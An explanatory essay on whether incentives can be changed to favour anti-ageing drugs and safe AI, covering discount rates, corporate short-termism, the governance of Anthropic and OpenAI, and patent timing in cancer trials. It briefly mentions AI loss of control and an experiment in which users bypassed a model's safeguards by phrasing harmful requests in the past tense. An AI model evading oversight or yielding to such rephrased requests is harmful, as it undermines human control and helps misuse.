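# Can society's incentives be changed to favour longevity and safe AI development?

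## What are incentives, and how can they fail the long run?

An incentive is a reward or penalty that a person expects to follow from a choice. An incentive structure is the set of rewards and penalties that rules, markets and institutions attach to choices. It includes what a patent earns, what a court can make a company pay, which research wins grants and what gets a minister re-elected. Under a bad incentive structure, people who all want the same thing can each act sensibly and still fail to get it. Slower human ageing and the safe development of artificial intelligence (AI) may both be examples. Many people want them, but companies, investors, insurers and governments often gain more by pursuing shorter-term or narrower goals.

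In his Nobel lecture, *Economic Performance through Time*, the economic historian Douglass North (1993) traced incentives to a society's laws, its unwritten norms and the way people enforce both. North argued that organisations form around whatever the rules reward, whether that is piracy or production. People also seek the knowledge that brings rewards, such as military technology in medieval Europe and later an accurate ship's clock, once there was a large reward for finding longitude at sea. The results aren't necessarily good for everyone. North thought that people with bargaining power usually write the formal rules to suit themselves.

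### The two goals

Most medicine deals with one disease at a time. A statin lowers cholesterol to prevent heart attacks, and a cancer drug attacks a tumour. Ageing raises the risk of heart disease, most cancers and dementia through changes in cells and tissues that build up over decades. A drug against ageing (a gerotherapeutic) would act on those changes and, if it worked, postpone several diseases at once. Someone who survives a cancer at 80 still has an 80-year-old's heart and brain, so curing single diseases adds less to life than one might expect. Researchers in the field mostly aim to lengthen healthspan, the years a person spends in good health, and not just to delay death.

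Safe AI development means building AI systems that do what people intend, resist misuse and stay under human control, and holding back a system when its developer cannot show that it is safe enough. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the feared harms into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological weapons. Malfunctions include ordinary errors and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from wide adoption, such as lost jobs or a weakening of people's ability to decide for themselves. Criminals already use AI for scams, but the case for worrying about harms from future systems rests on laboratory studies, modelling and theory. This difference affects incentives, because a harm that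 has not yet happened costs a company nothing this year.

### Delay, externality and contest

Suppose a flood wall would cost a town $10 million now and prevent $60 million of damage in about 30 years. The mayor, whose term ends in four years, would have to raise taxes before the next election and would leave office long before residents were grateful for the wall. This is a failure of delay, because the payoff lies beyond the decision-maker's time horizon (how far ahead a person or organisation takes the consequences of a decision into account).

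An externality is a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people who didn't make it. Suppose a dye works saves $1 million a year by emptying its waste into a river, and the fishing downstream loses $3 million. Even a patient owner will pollute, because the loss falls on someone else. North credits the economist Ronald Coase with explaining when such losses persist. If bargaining cost nothing, the parties would agree to whatever gave the largest total income. A single fishing company could pay the dye works $2 million to stop, and both would gain. But if the loss falls on 10,000 households at $300 each, finding them, agreeing on shares and enforcing the deal may cost more than the river is worth to them. Such costs are large in practice. North and John Wallis estimated that 45% of US national product in 1970 went to transacting. When the loss falls on people who are not yet born, they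 cannot bargain at all.

Benefits can also go to outsiders. The extreme case is a public good, which everyone can use but few will pay for alone. For example, ten companies might each gain $1 million from a published method for testing whether an AI system is dangerous. If the method costs $3 million to develop, the companies would gain $10 million together, but none will spend $3 million to gain $1 million, and each would prefer that another pay. A company could keep the method secret, but then most of the benefit would be lost.

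A contest rewards whoever comes first, even if all the competitors end up worse off. Suppose two newspapers have the same story, and each can either print at once or spend a day checking it. If both check, each sells 100,000 copies. If only one checks, it sells 20,000 and its rival sells 180,000. If neither checks, mistakes annoy readers and each sells 70,000. Printing at once sells more whatever the rival does, because a paper sells 180,000 copies rather than 100,000 if the rival checks, and 70,000 rather than 20,000 if it doesn't. So both print at once, and both sell less than if both had checked. An editor who decides alone to be careful only loses readers to the competitor. A limit that binds all competitors at once would help, such as an embargo that neither paper can break.

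A contest can be seen as an externality that rivals inflict on each other, but the distinction is still useful. The dye works gains from the current arrangement and will resist a change, whereas both newspapers lose and might welcome a restraint that they could trust to bind the other. The remedies also differ, since lengthening the mayor's horizon would help with the flood wall but do nothing for the river.

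Real cases mix the three. In research on ageing, delay and benefits to others seem to matter most. Trials are long, and they use up part of the patent term. In AI, risks to others and the race to be first matter more. Bengio and colleagues note that many AI harms fall on third parties, and that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

### What discounting does

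Preferring earlier gains can be reasonable, because a dollar today can earn interest and is therefore worth somewhat more than a dollar next year. The discount rate is the yearly percentage by which a future gain or loss counts for less than a present one. The present value of a future sum is that sum divided by (1 + r) raised to the power t, where r is the discount rate and t is the number of years. Over many years, small differences in r compound into very large differences in present value.

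| Discount rate | Value today of $1 million due in 30 years |
|---|---|
| 1.5% | about $640,000 |
| 2% | about $552,000 |
| 3% | about $412,000 |
| 7% | about $131,000 |
| 10% | about $57,000 |

At a 3% discount rate, the $60 million of damage the flood wall would prevent is worth about $24.7 million today, well above the wall's $10 million cost. At 10%, the avoided damage is worth only $3.4 million, so the town should spend its money on something else.

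In *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, a study for the UK Treasury, Freeman and Groom (2026) build a discount rate from several parts. They start with 0.5% for pure time preference, which is plain impatience. They then add 1.875% because they expect people to get richer, and an extra pound means less to richer people. This figure is the expected growth in consumption per person, 1.5% a year, multiplied by 1.25, a measure of how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. They subtract 0.5% because a rare disaster might leave the future poorer than the present, which would make savings especially valuable. The total is 1.875%, but after comparing it with bond yields and expert opinion they settle on 2%. They add another 1% because the benefits of most public projects are risky and tend to shrink when the economy does. That makes 3% for the first 30 years, with lower rates for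 later ones. In November 2026 the UK government cut its headline rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026).

Freeman and Groom recommend 1.5% for projects that are most beneficial in a catastrophe, such as pandemic preparedness and protection against the largest terrorist attacks. Safeguards against an AI disaster seem to fit this description.

Experts agree more than this chain of assumptions might suggest. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed over 200 academics who had published on the subject. Their recommended long-run rates, before any allowance for a project's own risk, ranged from 0 to 10%, but the median was 2%, and 92% of the experts were comfortable with some rate between 1 and 3%. The most common answer for pure time preference, the discount applied to people's wellbeing merely because it comes later, was zero. Many of these experts therefore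 discounted for other reasons, above all economic growth.

Governments do not always follow the experts on discount rates. US federal guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of regulations used rates of 3% and 7% until a 2023 revision set a central rate of 2%, according to *Circular A-4* (2025), an overview in an economics journal. The White House budget office withdrew the revision in February 2025 and restored the 2003 text (*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). OIRA, the White House office that reviews regulations, applies 7% when it totals the costs and savings of new rules (*Accounting Methods under EO 14192*). Moving from 2% to 7% cuts the weight of a benefit 30 years away by about three quarters.

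People neglect the future when they give it less weight than reasonable discounting would. If the mayor accepts a 3% discount rate and agrees that the wall is worth more than twice its cost, but still refuses to build it because of the election, that is neglect. Neglect is harder to identify in companies. In *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) collected the rates that about 3,000 firms had mentioned in calls with analysts. On average, firms required returns 3 percentage points above their cost of capital, which is the return investors demand of them. Among US firms, the gap between the required return and the firm's own estimate of its cost of capital grew from 3 points in 2002 to 5 in 2020, and this growth held back investment. A gap of 3 points matters little over one year, but a firm that used 11% instead of its 8% cost of capital would value a payoff 30 years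 away at less than half as much. A high rate may be a sign of neglect, but it isn't proof, since Gormsen and Huber attribute the widening gap to market power, risk and firms' habit of leaving their discount rates unchanged for years while interest rates fell.

A low discount rate does not solve every problem, because a company that did not discount the future at all would still ignore costs that fall on other people.

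### Is the science just hard?

Incentives may be a side issue, because a prize or a tax does not by itself remove the scientific and technical problems in either field. Ageing involves many biological processes at once, and a trial that measures whether people live longer takes years, whoever pays for it. In AI, Bengio and colleagues list gaps in scientific understanding separately from market failures. Developers train a model on a mathematical objective that captures only part of what they want from it. Researchers often cannot trace why a model gave a particular answer, and tests before release predict its later behaviour poorly. In one experiment, users could bypass a model's safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

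To help tell the two explanations apart, we can look for useful measures that people know about but don't use. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that developers can keep a model from learning about biological threats by filtering its training data. If a company knew that such a filter worked, could afford it and left it out anyway, ignorance would not be the reason. In ageing research, an example would be a cheap old compound that looks promising in animals but that nobody will pay to test in people. A better test, where historical cases exist, is to compare projects of similar scientific difficulty that differ in how soon or how well they pay. If more effort goes to the projects that pay sooner or better, incentives matter. If years of heavy funding produce no results, the science is probably the obstacle.

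These explanations are hard to tell apart, because an unused measure may have costs that outsiders cannot see and no two research problems are equally hard. They also overlap. North held that the direction of change depends on the payoffs people expect from different kinds of knowledge, so some of today's ignorance may exist because nobody paid for the research earlier. Bengio and colleagues point out that misaligned incentives can persist even when good evidence is available, so better science might be necessary but not sufficient. Mistaken beliefs are another explanation on North's account, since people act on incomplete information and on ideas that are often wrong. If a board sincerely thinks its AI system is harmless, better evidence may change its decisions more than a better reward would.

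### Replacing the profit motive or working within it

If incentives are a large part of the trouble, a radical answer is to stop relying on profit. Advocates argue that companies profit from pushing costs onto others, and that governments will always be repairing the damage because they cannot foresee all of these costs. Repairs could come too late for a technology whose first grave failure might be irreversible. North's remark about bargaining power supports their case, because companies that stand to lose from a reform have the money and the motive to weaken it.

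Opponents of replacing the profit motive point out that people have argued over alternatives for about 150 years, through a Cold War between nuclear powers, and that the large planned economies did not produce a model many would now copy. A narrower objection seems stronger to me.

Delay and contest would both remain if profit were abolished. The mayor in the flood example earns no profit, and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons without shareholders. Bengio and colleagues observe that governments increasingly treat AI as economically and strategically important, and may neglect safety if they think other countries do. Taking profit out of AI in one country might leave the work to its armed forces. North argues that voters have little reason to inform themselves, because a single vote almost never decides an election, and that they have few means of enforcing the promises they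 vote for. Moving decisions from markets to politics therefore replaces one faulty incentive structure with another.

Targeted changes keep the market but alter payoffs where it fails, by bringing rewards forward, charging for harms or binding all competitors to a common rule. Their main attraction is that a government can try one, see what happens and withdraw it over a period of years. There is some evidence that companies respond. Gormsen and Huber found that after 2016, as money flowed into sustainable funds, environmentally friendly firms came to see their capital as much cheaper relative to that of polluting firms. Some of the largest energy companies began using lower discount rates for their renewable divisions. These findings alone do not show how much the companies changed what they built.

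The worry about unforeseen harms remains, and it is more serious for AI than for ageing, but it is mainly an objection to narrow rules. A law that makes a company pay for whatever harm it causes does not require anyone to list the harms beforehand, though the company must be able to afford the damages.

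## Do companies look too little ahead, and can ownership rules help?

Corporate short-termism means giving up some of a company's long-run value to make its near-term results look better. Critics usually blame the stock market, arguing that investors judge managers every quarter, so managers cut projects that take a long time to pay off. A drug against ageing or a method for controlling AI may take a very long time. If the critics are right, society could fix much of the problem by changing who owns companies, who votes in them and how they pay executives.

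### What managers give up to meet earnings targets

In *The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting*, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 finance executives and interviewed 20 more. To avoid missing an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance. About 55% said they would delay a new project even if it cost the company a little value, and 78% would give up some value for smoother earnings. The executives were answering about hypothetical choices, and cutting an advertising budget isn't always a mistake, but they had little reason to make themselves look worse than they were.

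Evidence on what firms actually do is more mixed. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, 2015) matched listed US firms with private firms of similar size in the same industries. The private firms invested about 6.8% of their assets a year and the listed ones about 3.7%. Listed firms also reacted less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices move sharply on earnings news, which fits the critics' argument. But these figures cover assets such as buildings and equipment, not research. *Investment Differences Between Public and Private Firms* (Naomi Feldman, Laura Kawano, Elena Patel and colleagues, 2021) used US tax returns, which include research spending. It found that listed firms invested more than comparable private ones, especially in research, and that firms shifted their spending towards research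 after they listed. Most of the spending that matters for ageing and AI is research, so the tax data seem the better guide.

Stephen Terry's *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023) found that research grew more slowly at firms that just met analysts' profit forecasts than at firms that just missed them, as one would expect if some of the firms that met them had cut research to do so. Managers who just missed earned less. Terry then used a model to estimate how the pressure to meet forecasts affects the whole economy. In the model, the pressure also does some good, because it stops managers from spending on their own pet projects. On balance, it lowered growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, a real but modest loss that would leave output about 1.5% lower after 30 years.

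A cleaner test uses executives' own pay. Companies often give a chief executive shares that cannot be sold until a fixed date, when they "vest". Because the board set that date years earlier, it is unlikely to depend on how good the company's current projects are. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Alex Edmans, Vivian Fang and Katharina Lewellen, 2017) found that growth in research and capital spending slowed in quarters when more of the chief executive's shares vested. *The Long-Term Consequences of Short-Term Incentives* (Edmans, Fang and Allen Huang, 2022) found more share buybacks and acquisitions at such times, followed by worse share returns over the next few years. So a chief executive's personal time horizon does affect what the company does, even when its owners would prefer otherwise.

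### The case that markets are patient enough

Critics have warned since about 1980 that US companies are too focused on the short term, but the finance professor Steven Kaplan finds little sign of the damage this should have caused. *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) argues that if firms had passed up good investments for that long, their profits should have fallen, yet profits were close to record levels when Kaplan wrote. Venture capital funds, which back young companies years before they earn anything, should also have earned very high returns from the projects that listed firms neglected, but their returns since the late 1990s have been fairly ordinary.

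In *Missing the Target* (2022), the legal scholar Mark Roe points out that US companies' research spending has grown relative to the economy, and that the stock market has put its highest values on technology firms whose profits lay far ahead. He also argues that people often call a company short-sighted when it is merely selfish, as a patient owner of the dye works would be.

High profits are weaker evidence than Kaplan suggests. They may come from market power, which Gormsen and Huber also gave as a reason firms can keep demanding such high returns on new projects. Profits also wouldn't show what research went undone, particularly if most of its benefits would have gone to outsiders. But Roe's distinction between short-sightedness and selfishness remains convincing, and AI is a good test of it.

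### How patient are AI's investors?

The New York Times reported in September 2024 that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, expected to lose about $5 billion that year on revenue of $3.7 billion. Six months later, investors led by SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion in the company.

The sums have since grown. In November 2026 OpenAI's rival Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public for the first time, at $83 each. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) puts the total at nearly $120 billion, including a private sale to Google, Nvidia and five other technology companies. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as a year earlier.

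Judging roughly by the share price, buyers were looking well beyond next year's earnings. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that 846.8 million shares made up about 5% of the company. That implies some 17 billion shares and a value of about $1.4 trillion, or 20 times a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, cites an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which would make that value almost 190 times a year's operating profit.

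Anthropic's accounts showed a loss of about $80 billion, but Mowshowitz explains that this came from revaluing notes that convert into shares, which cost more on paper as the company's value rose. Cash flow in the first half of 2026 was positive, at $3.9 billion. The heavy spending is still to come. Zinner puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the year after September, slightly more than a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), the company will probably spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions.

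These investors may be greedy rather than patient. When revenue grows twelvefold in a year, the payoff may not seem distant, and some surely hope to sell their shares to someone more optimistic. But they aren't forcing the company to show a large profit now, so a short horizon cannot be the main reason AI companies neglect safety, to the extent that they do.

Longer horizons would still help a little, since an owner who expects most of the profits in 2040 has reason to fear a disaster that ruins the company in 2030. But shareholders can lose only what their shares are worth. Suppose a disaster would do $10 trillion of damage, and a $3 billion precaution would cut its probability by 0.1 percentage points. The precaution is worth $10 billion to society but at most $1.4 billion to the owners of a $1.4 trillion company, so they would refuse it however patient they were. Patience can even make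 things worse, because it raises the value of dominating the market later and so adds to the pressure on labs to race.

### Changing pay, reports and votes

Even so, short-termism has costs, and the evidence for some remedies is fairly good. *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Caroline Flammer and Pratima Bansal, 2017) examines about 800 shareholder proposals to tie executives' pay to long-term results. Companies whose shareholders want such pay probably differ from other companies in many ways, so the study compares proposals that barely passed with proposals that barely failed. A company where 50.5% voted yes is much like one where 49.5% did, so chance largely decides which gets the new pay plan. Where the proposals passed, the companies' value and operating performance improved, and they invested more in innovation and in relations with groups such as employees and customers.

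This evidence is persuasive about companies where the vote was close, but less so about others. It also concerns what benefits the company. An AI developer whose managers think ten years ahead might spend more on research, but the pay plan would not make the managers choose safety research over building a more powerful model.

Less frequent reporting has political support, but the evidence that it would increase long-term investment is mixed. In September 2025 President Trump called for US companies to report every six months instead of every quarter, and Paul Atkins, who chairs the Securities and Exchange Commission, said the agency would propose a change. US firms moved from annual to half-yearly and then quarterly reports at different times between 1950 and 1970. *Frequent Financial Reporting and Managerial Myopia* (Arthur Kraft, Rahul Vashishtha and Mohan Venkatachalam, 2018) found that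 firms cut investment substantially after they began reporting more often. Britain required quarterly statements from 2007 and dropped the rule in 2014. *Consequences of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (Suresh Nallareddy, Robert Pozen and Shivaram Rajgopal, 2017) found no clear effect on investment from either change. Fewer than one in ten British companies had stopped issuing quarterly reports by the end of 2015. The British case is probably the better guide, because analysts now publish forecasts and expect news whether or not the law requires it. Half-yearly reports would also leave outsiders with less information about companies that already disclose little.

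Another idea is to give long-term shareholders more votes. Under a 2014 French law, registered shares in listed companies carry two votes once the same shareholder has held them for two years, unless shareholders opt out by a two-thirds majority. The board of the carmaker Renault proposed keeping one vote per share, but in April 2015 the French government, already a large shareholder, raised its stake to almost 20% and defeated the proposal. Extra votes give more power to whoever holds shares longest, which may be a government or a family with aims of its own.

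Founders can also keep control by selling shares with fewer votes than their own. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of US listings in 2025 had more than one class of share, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Technology companies that listed this way since 1980 beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points. But founders of the most promising companies can most easily insist on keeping control, so the gap doesn't prove that founder control caused the success.

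### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone beyond extra votes. Both are public benefit corporations, companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its application to sell shares to the public, the company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

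Becoming a public benefit corporation mostly gives directors permission to consider more than shareholders' financial interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), uses the sale of Twitter to Elon Musk as an example. Twitter's directors might have thought Musk was the wrong owner for a public forum, but his offer was so far above their advisers' valuation that refusing it would have breached their duty to shareholders. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered more than the price.

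However, directors who are allowed to put the public benefit ahead of profit aren't forced to do so. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue over how directors balance the two, and only if together they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. A person harmed by the company's AI can't bring such a suit. Courts will also accept almost any informed decision by directors who have no personal conflict of interest. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. The other listed public benefit corporations, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller, so they offer little guide to what happens when the public purpose costs billions.

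### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to do more than permit the company to pursue its public purpose. The Trust has up to five trustees, who are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. It holds one special share that carries no claim on profits but lets it elect and remove four of the seven directors. The trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders helped pick the first trustees, which could either protect the mission or make the trustees less independent.

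The founders also have a special share, which gives a company owned by the seven of them 50.1% of the votes on general matters, enough to fill the other three board seats. Selling more shares to the public does not dilute these votes. If a majority of the founders cannot agree on how to use them, they follow the votes of ordinary shareholders. The founders' share lapses after 90 days with fewer than three founders remaining, while the Trust's share has no expiry date.

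On paper, the Trust outvotes the founders on the board by four to three. But 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese news article on the filing, reports that the board's nominating committee can reject the Trust's choice for one of its four seats, the "designated" seat, and put the matter to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The committee can do the same if the Trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. In a serious dispute, the Trust would be sure of only three seats, the founders would have three, and the employees could decide the seventh. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

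The nominating committee isn't independent of the founders either. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the committee includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder. Nasdaq normally requires independent members, but it exempts companies that a single holder controls, and the Trust's power over the board counts as control. That power therefore helped a founder join the committee that can challenge the Trust's choice.

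Nobody has yet seen the Trust openly fight Anthropic's management, but its handling of a board vacancy was not encouraging. One of the Trust's directors resigned in May 2026, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) reports that the Trust had not named a replacement by early October. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, and the charter then in force let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie. Because it left the seat empty, the Trust had no working majority for more than four months.

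It is also unclear whether the board would ever be asked to decide on releasing a dangerous model. The Trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). Kevin Frazier, a law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen any explicit rule in the prospectus requiring the board to decide on such a release. If the directors learn of a problem only after the launch, the power to replace them comes too late to prevent the release.

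### Who controls OpenAI?

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later created a for-profit subsidiary. The nonprofit's board had the legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and used it in November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

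An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not a concern about safety, had prompted the dismissal, so the episode didn't directly test whether a board can stop a dangerous product. But it did show the limits of the board's power, because the directors could dismiss the chief executive but staff and investors controlled most of what made OpenAI valuable. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were waiting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion.

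The next change came through fundraising. OpenAI had capped what its early investors could earn, with any excess going to the nonprofit. Under SoftBank's 2025 deal, the promised $40 billion could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of that year. An early restructuring plan would have taken control away from the nonprofit. OpenAI dropped that part in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal authority over the charity's assets. Their power to object preserved the nonprofit's control, which the board might not have kept on its own.

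In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, and investors got ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, holds 26% of the equity but appoints and removes every director of the business, Stokel-Walker reports. An agreement with California's attorney general also lets the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.

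| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks most directors | The Trust elects and removes four of seven, with a check on one seat | The Foundation appoints and removes all of them |
| Who picks the rest | The founders' share, while it lasts | No one else |
| Power of outside investors | At most 49.9% of general votes, and none for Amazon or Google | They cannot appoint directors |
| Who can stop a release | Unclear from the prospectus | The chief executive decides, but the Foundation's safety committee can order a halt |

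OpenAI's arrangement looks stronger, because someone other than management has explicit power over releases. Its weakness is that many of the same people sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits" when serving on both. The Foundation itself also gets richer as the business grows, and so has more to give away. To reduce the conflict, the safety committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board. The safety researcher Paul Christiano joined that board in September 2026 and can observe the commercial board's meetings but not vote.

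### What a stock listing changes

Selling shares has not given Anthropic's new investors much control. Zinner reports that Amazon owns about 14.6% of the company and Google about 13.4%, and that neither can vote on general matters. The listing also reduced outside investors' formal power. Holders of preferred shares, which venture investors typically buy, used to elect one director, but the founders' share now carries that right.

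Shareholders can put pressure on a company even without votes. Google, Nvidia and other shareholders also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, and their contracts determine when it can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a payment. Zinner finds no sign that a supplier has used these rights to influence the company. But a company with hundreds of billions of dollars in bills to pay needs its next model to sell. Sharma (2026) suggests in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* that investors should test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

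Anthropic could afford a pause of a few months in the next year or so. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on hand before the listing, and Zinner reports that the company expects to keep about $117 billion from the share sales. Together that is more than three times the payments due in the year after September, so a pause would hurt the company but wouldn't bankrupt it. Later, its commitments could exceed its savings, and a pause would become much harder to afford.

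A listing also lets employees see each day what their shares are worth and sell them once any restrictions end. A halted release might then cost some of them millions of dollars. These same employees may have to settle a dispute over the Trust's designated director, just as the staff at OpenAI made the board's decision impossible to carry out. Having trustees without a financial interest is a sensible precaution, but those trustees would be asking for support from employees who have a very large one.

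## Why do few companies develop drugs against ageing?

A company with a promising drug against ageing would have to spend years proving to a regulator that the drug works before selling it, whereas an AI company can start selling a model soon after finishing it. The drug's patent would be running out during those years, so even investors as patient as Anthropic's might decline to fund it.

### The patent clock

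A patent gives its owner the sole right to sell an invention for a fixed time, 20 years from filing in the United States. Drug companies file before they test a compound in people, because a rival might file first or a leak might make the compound unpatentable. They can't sell the drug until the regulator approves it. The time between invention and approval is called the commercialisation lag, and each extra year removes a year of protected sales. When the patent ends, other manufacturers sell cheap copies and most of the profit disappears.

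Suppose a drug would earn its maker 1 unit a year (say, $100 million) while the patent lasts and nothing afterwards. The company discounts future earnings at 10% a year. The drug is also worth 1 unit a year to society, forever from approval onwards, and society discounts at 3%.

| | 5-year trial | 15-year trial |
|---|---|---|
| Years of protected sales | 15 | 5 |
| Value to the company today | 4.7 | 0.9 |
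| The same, with the extra patent years US law allows | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Value to society today | 28.8 | 21.4 |

The longer trial cuts the drug's value to the company by about 80% but its value to society by only about 26%. Part of the company's loss comes from waiting, since 15 years of profits are worth 1.8 instead of 4.7 if they start a decade later. The company also loses ten of those 15 years, which halves the remaining value.

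The extra patent years come from the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984. A company can regain half a year of patent for each year its drug spent in trials, up to five years, but the extension cannot bring its protection after approval above 14 years. The company regains the full five years after the 15-year trial but none after the 5-year trial, because it then already has 15 years left.

### Evidence from cancer trials

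In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams (2015) looked for this effect in cancer research. Their model compares a drug's monopoly life with its total life. Monopoly life is the number of years of protected sales the company can expect, discounted at the company's rate. Total life is the number of years the drug will be useful, patented or not, discounted at society's rate. Both allow for the chance that the drug fails. The company develops the drug if monopoly life times yearly profit at least covers the cost of development. Society should want the drug if total life times its yearly benefit covers the same cost. The market will therefore lack drugs that are worth developing for society but not for the company.

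If the company is no more impatient than society, monopoly life divided by total life equals 1 − δⁿ, where n is the number of patent years left at approval and δ is the fraction of a benefit's value that remains after a year's delay, given interest and the risk that a better drug comes along. With δ at 0.95, a company with 15 patent years left has protected sales for 54% of the drug's discounted useful life, compared with 23% if it has five years left. An impatient company loses still more from a long lag, because it gives too little weight to the few protected years that remain. Even during those years, the company's profit is only part of the drug's value to society. In earlier studies cited by Budish and colleagues, estimates of drug companies' share of the social value of their inventions mostly range from 2 to 20%.

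The model is hard to test because nobody can observe a drug that no one developed. Cancer drugs make a test possible, because they usually have to lengthen life, so trials take longer when patients survive longer. Two prostate cancer trials from 2011 illustrate the difference. One enrolled men whose cancer had spread, followed them for a median of 12.8 months and took three years in all. The other enrolled men with early cancer, followed them for 9.1 years and took 18 years in all. A private company paid for the short trial, and the US National Cancer Institute paid for the long one.

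Budish and colleagues counted trials from 1973 to 2011 in the Institute's registry and matched them to patients' survival.

| Aim of the trial | Five-year survival | Number of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Treat cancer that has returned | Poor | 17,679 |
| Treat cancer that has spread to distant organs | About 10% | 11,923 |
| Treat cancer that has spread nearby | About 50% | 10,404 |
| Treat cancer that has not spread | About 70% | 6,083 |
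| Prevent cancer | Not applicable | 523 |

Across 201 combinations of cancer type and stage, a survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.7% fewer trials. The pattern remained after adjusting for the number of patients or the years of life lost to each cancer. But drugs for early cancers might be harder to find. And even a government that cared only about patients would prefer quick projects to slow ones, other things being equal.

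Evidence from blood cancers helps address the first of these doubts. For leukaemias and lymphomas, regulators have long accepted a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for a later outcome such as survival. Doctors can see from blood cell counts and bone marrow whether a drug is working, so a trial need not last longer just because patients live longer. In a sample of approvals, 92% of those for blood cancers relied on a surrogate, compared with 53% for other cancers. At a given survival rate, blood cancers had about 112% more trials, and the number did not fall as survival rose. The exception was the deadliest blood cancers, which had no more trials than other equally deadly cancers. This fits the idea that trial length matters, because trials in very deadly cancers are short anyway. If blood cancers were just easier to study, the deadliest of them should also have attracted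 more trials.

To address the second doubt, Budish and colleagues compared public and private trials. A survival rate 10 percentage points higher was associated with 8.6% fewer public trials and about 13% fewer private ones. So public funders also avoid slow projects, but companies avoid them more. The registry names a sponsor for only about half of the trials. Of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor, essentially all had public funding.

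Cancer prevention shows the same pattern. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved six drugs or vaccines to prevent cancer. Four relied on surrogate endpoints. For example, the makers of the cervical cancer vaccines showed that the vaccines prevented infection with the virus responsible. The other two, tamoxifen for breast cancer and BCG for bladder cancer, relied on publicly funded trials. No company had funded a cancer prevention drug through to approval without a surrogate endpoint.

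To estimate how many years of life patients lose because trials are slow, Budish and colleagues compared cancer survival in 1973 and 2003. Blood cancers improved at every level of initial survival, whereas other cancers improved mainly where survival had been poor. If the other cancers had improved as much as blood cancers, their five-year survival in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average. In these data, raising a patient's chance of surviving five years from 0 to 100% adds 8.1 years of life, so 13.2 points would add 1.07 years per patient. For all Americans diagnosed with one of these cancers in 2003 alone, the loss is about 890,000 years of life, worth $89 billion at $100,000 a year.

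### How far to trust the cancer study

The $89 billion is a rough figure, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion. It also includes more than the effect of bad incentives, because patients would gain from faster trials even if companies and society had exactly the same priorities. Survival rates can also mislead, because when doctors find a tumour earlier, the patient lives longer after diagnosis without necessarily dying any later. But screening spread mostly for breast and prostate cancer, so it should have inflated survival rates for cancers other than blood cancers.

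Differences in the science are harder to rule out. The comparison of the deadliest cancers excludes an advantage that all blood cancers share, but less deadly blood cancers may still be easier to treat than early solid tumours. The public trials are therefore important supporting evidence, but they aren't conclusive either, because many of them test new uses for drugs that companies have already developed.

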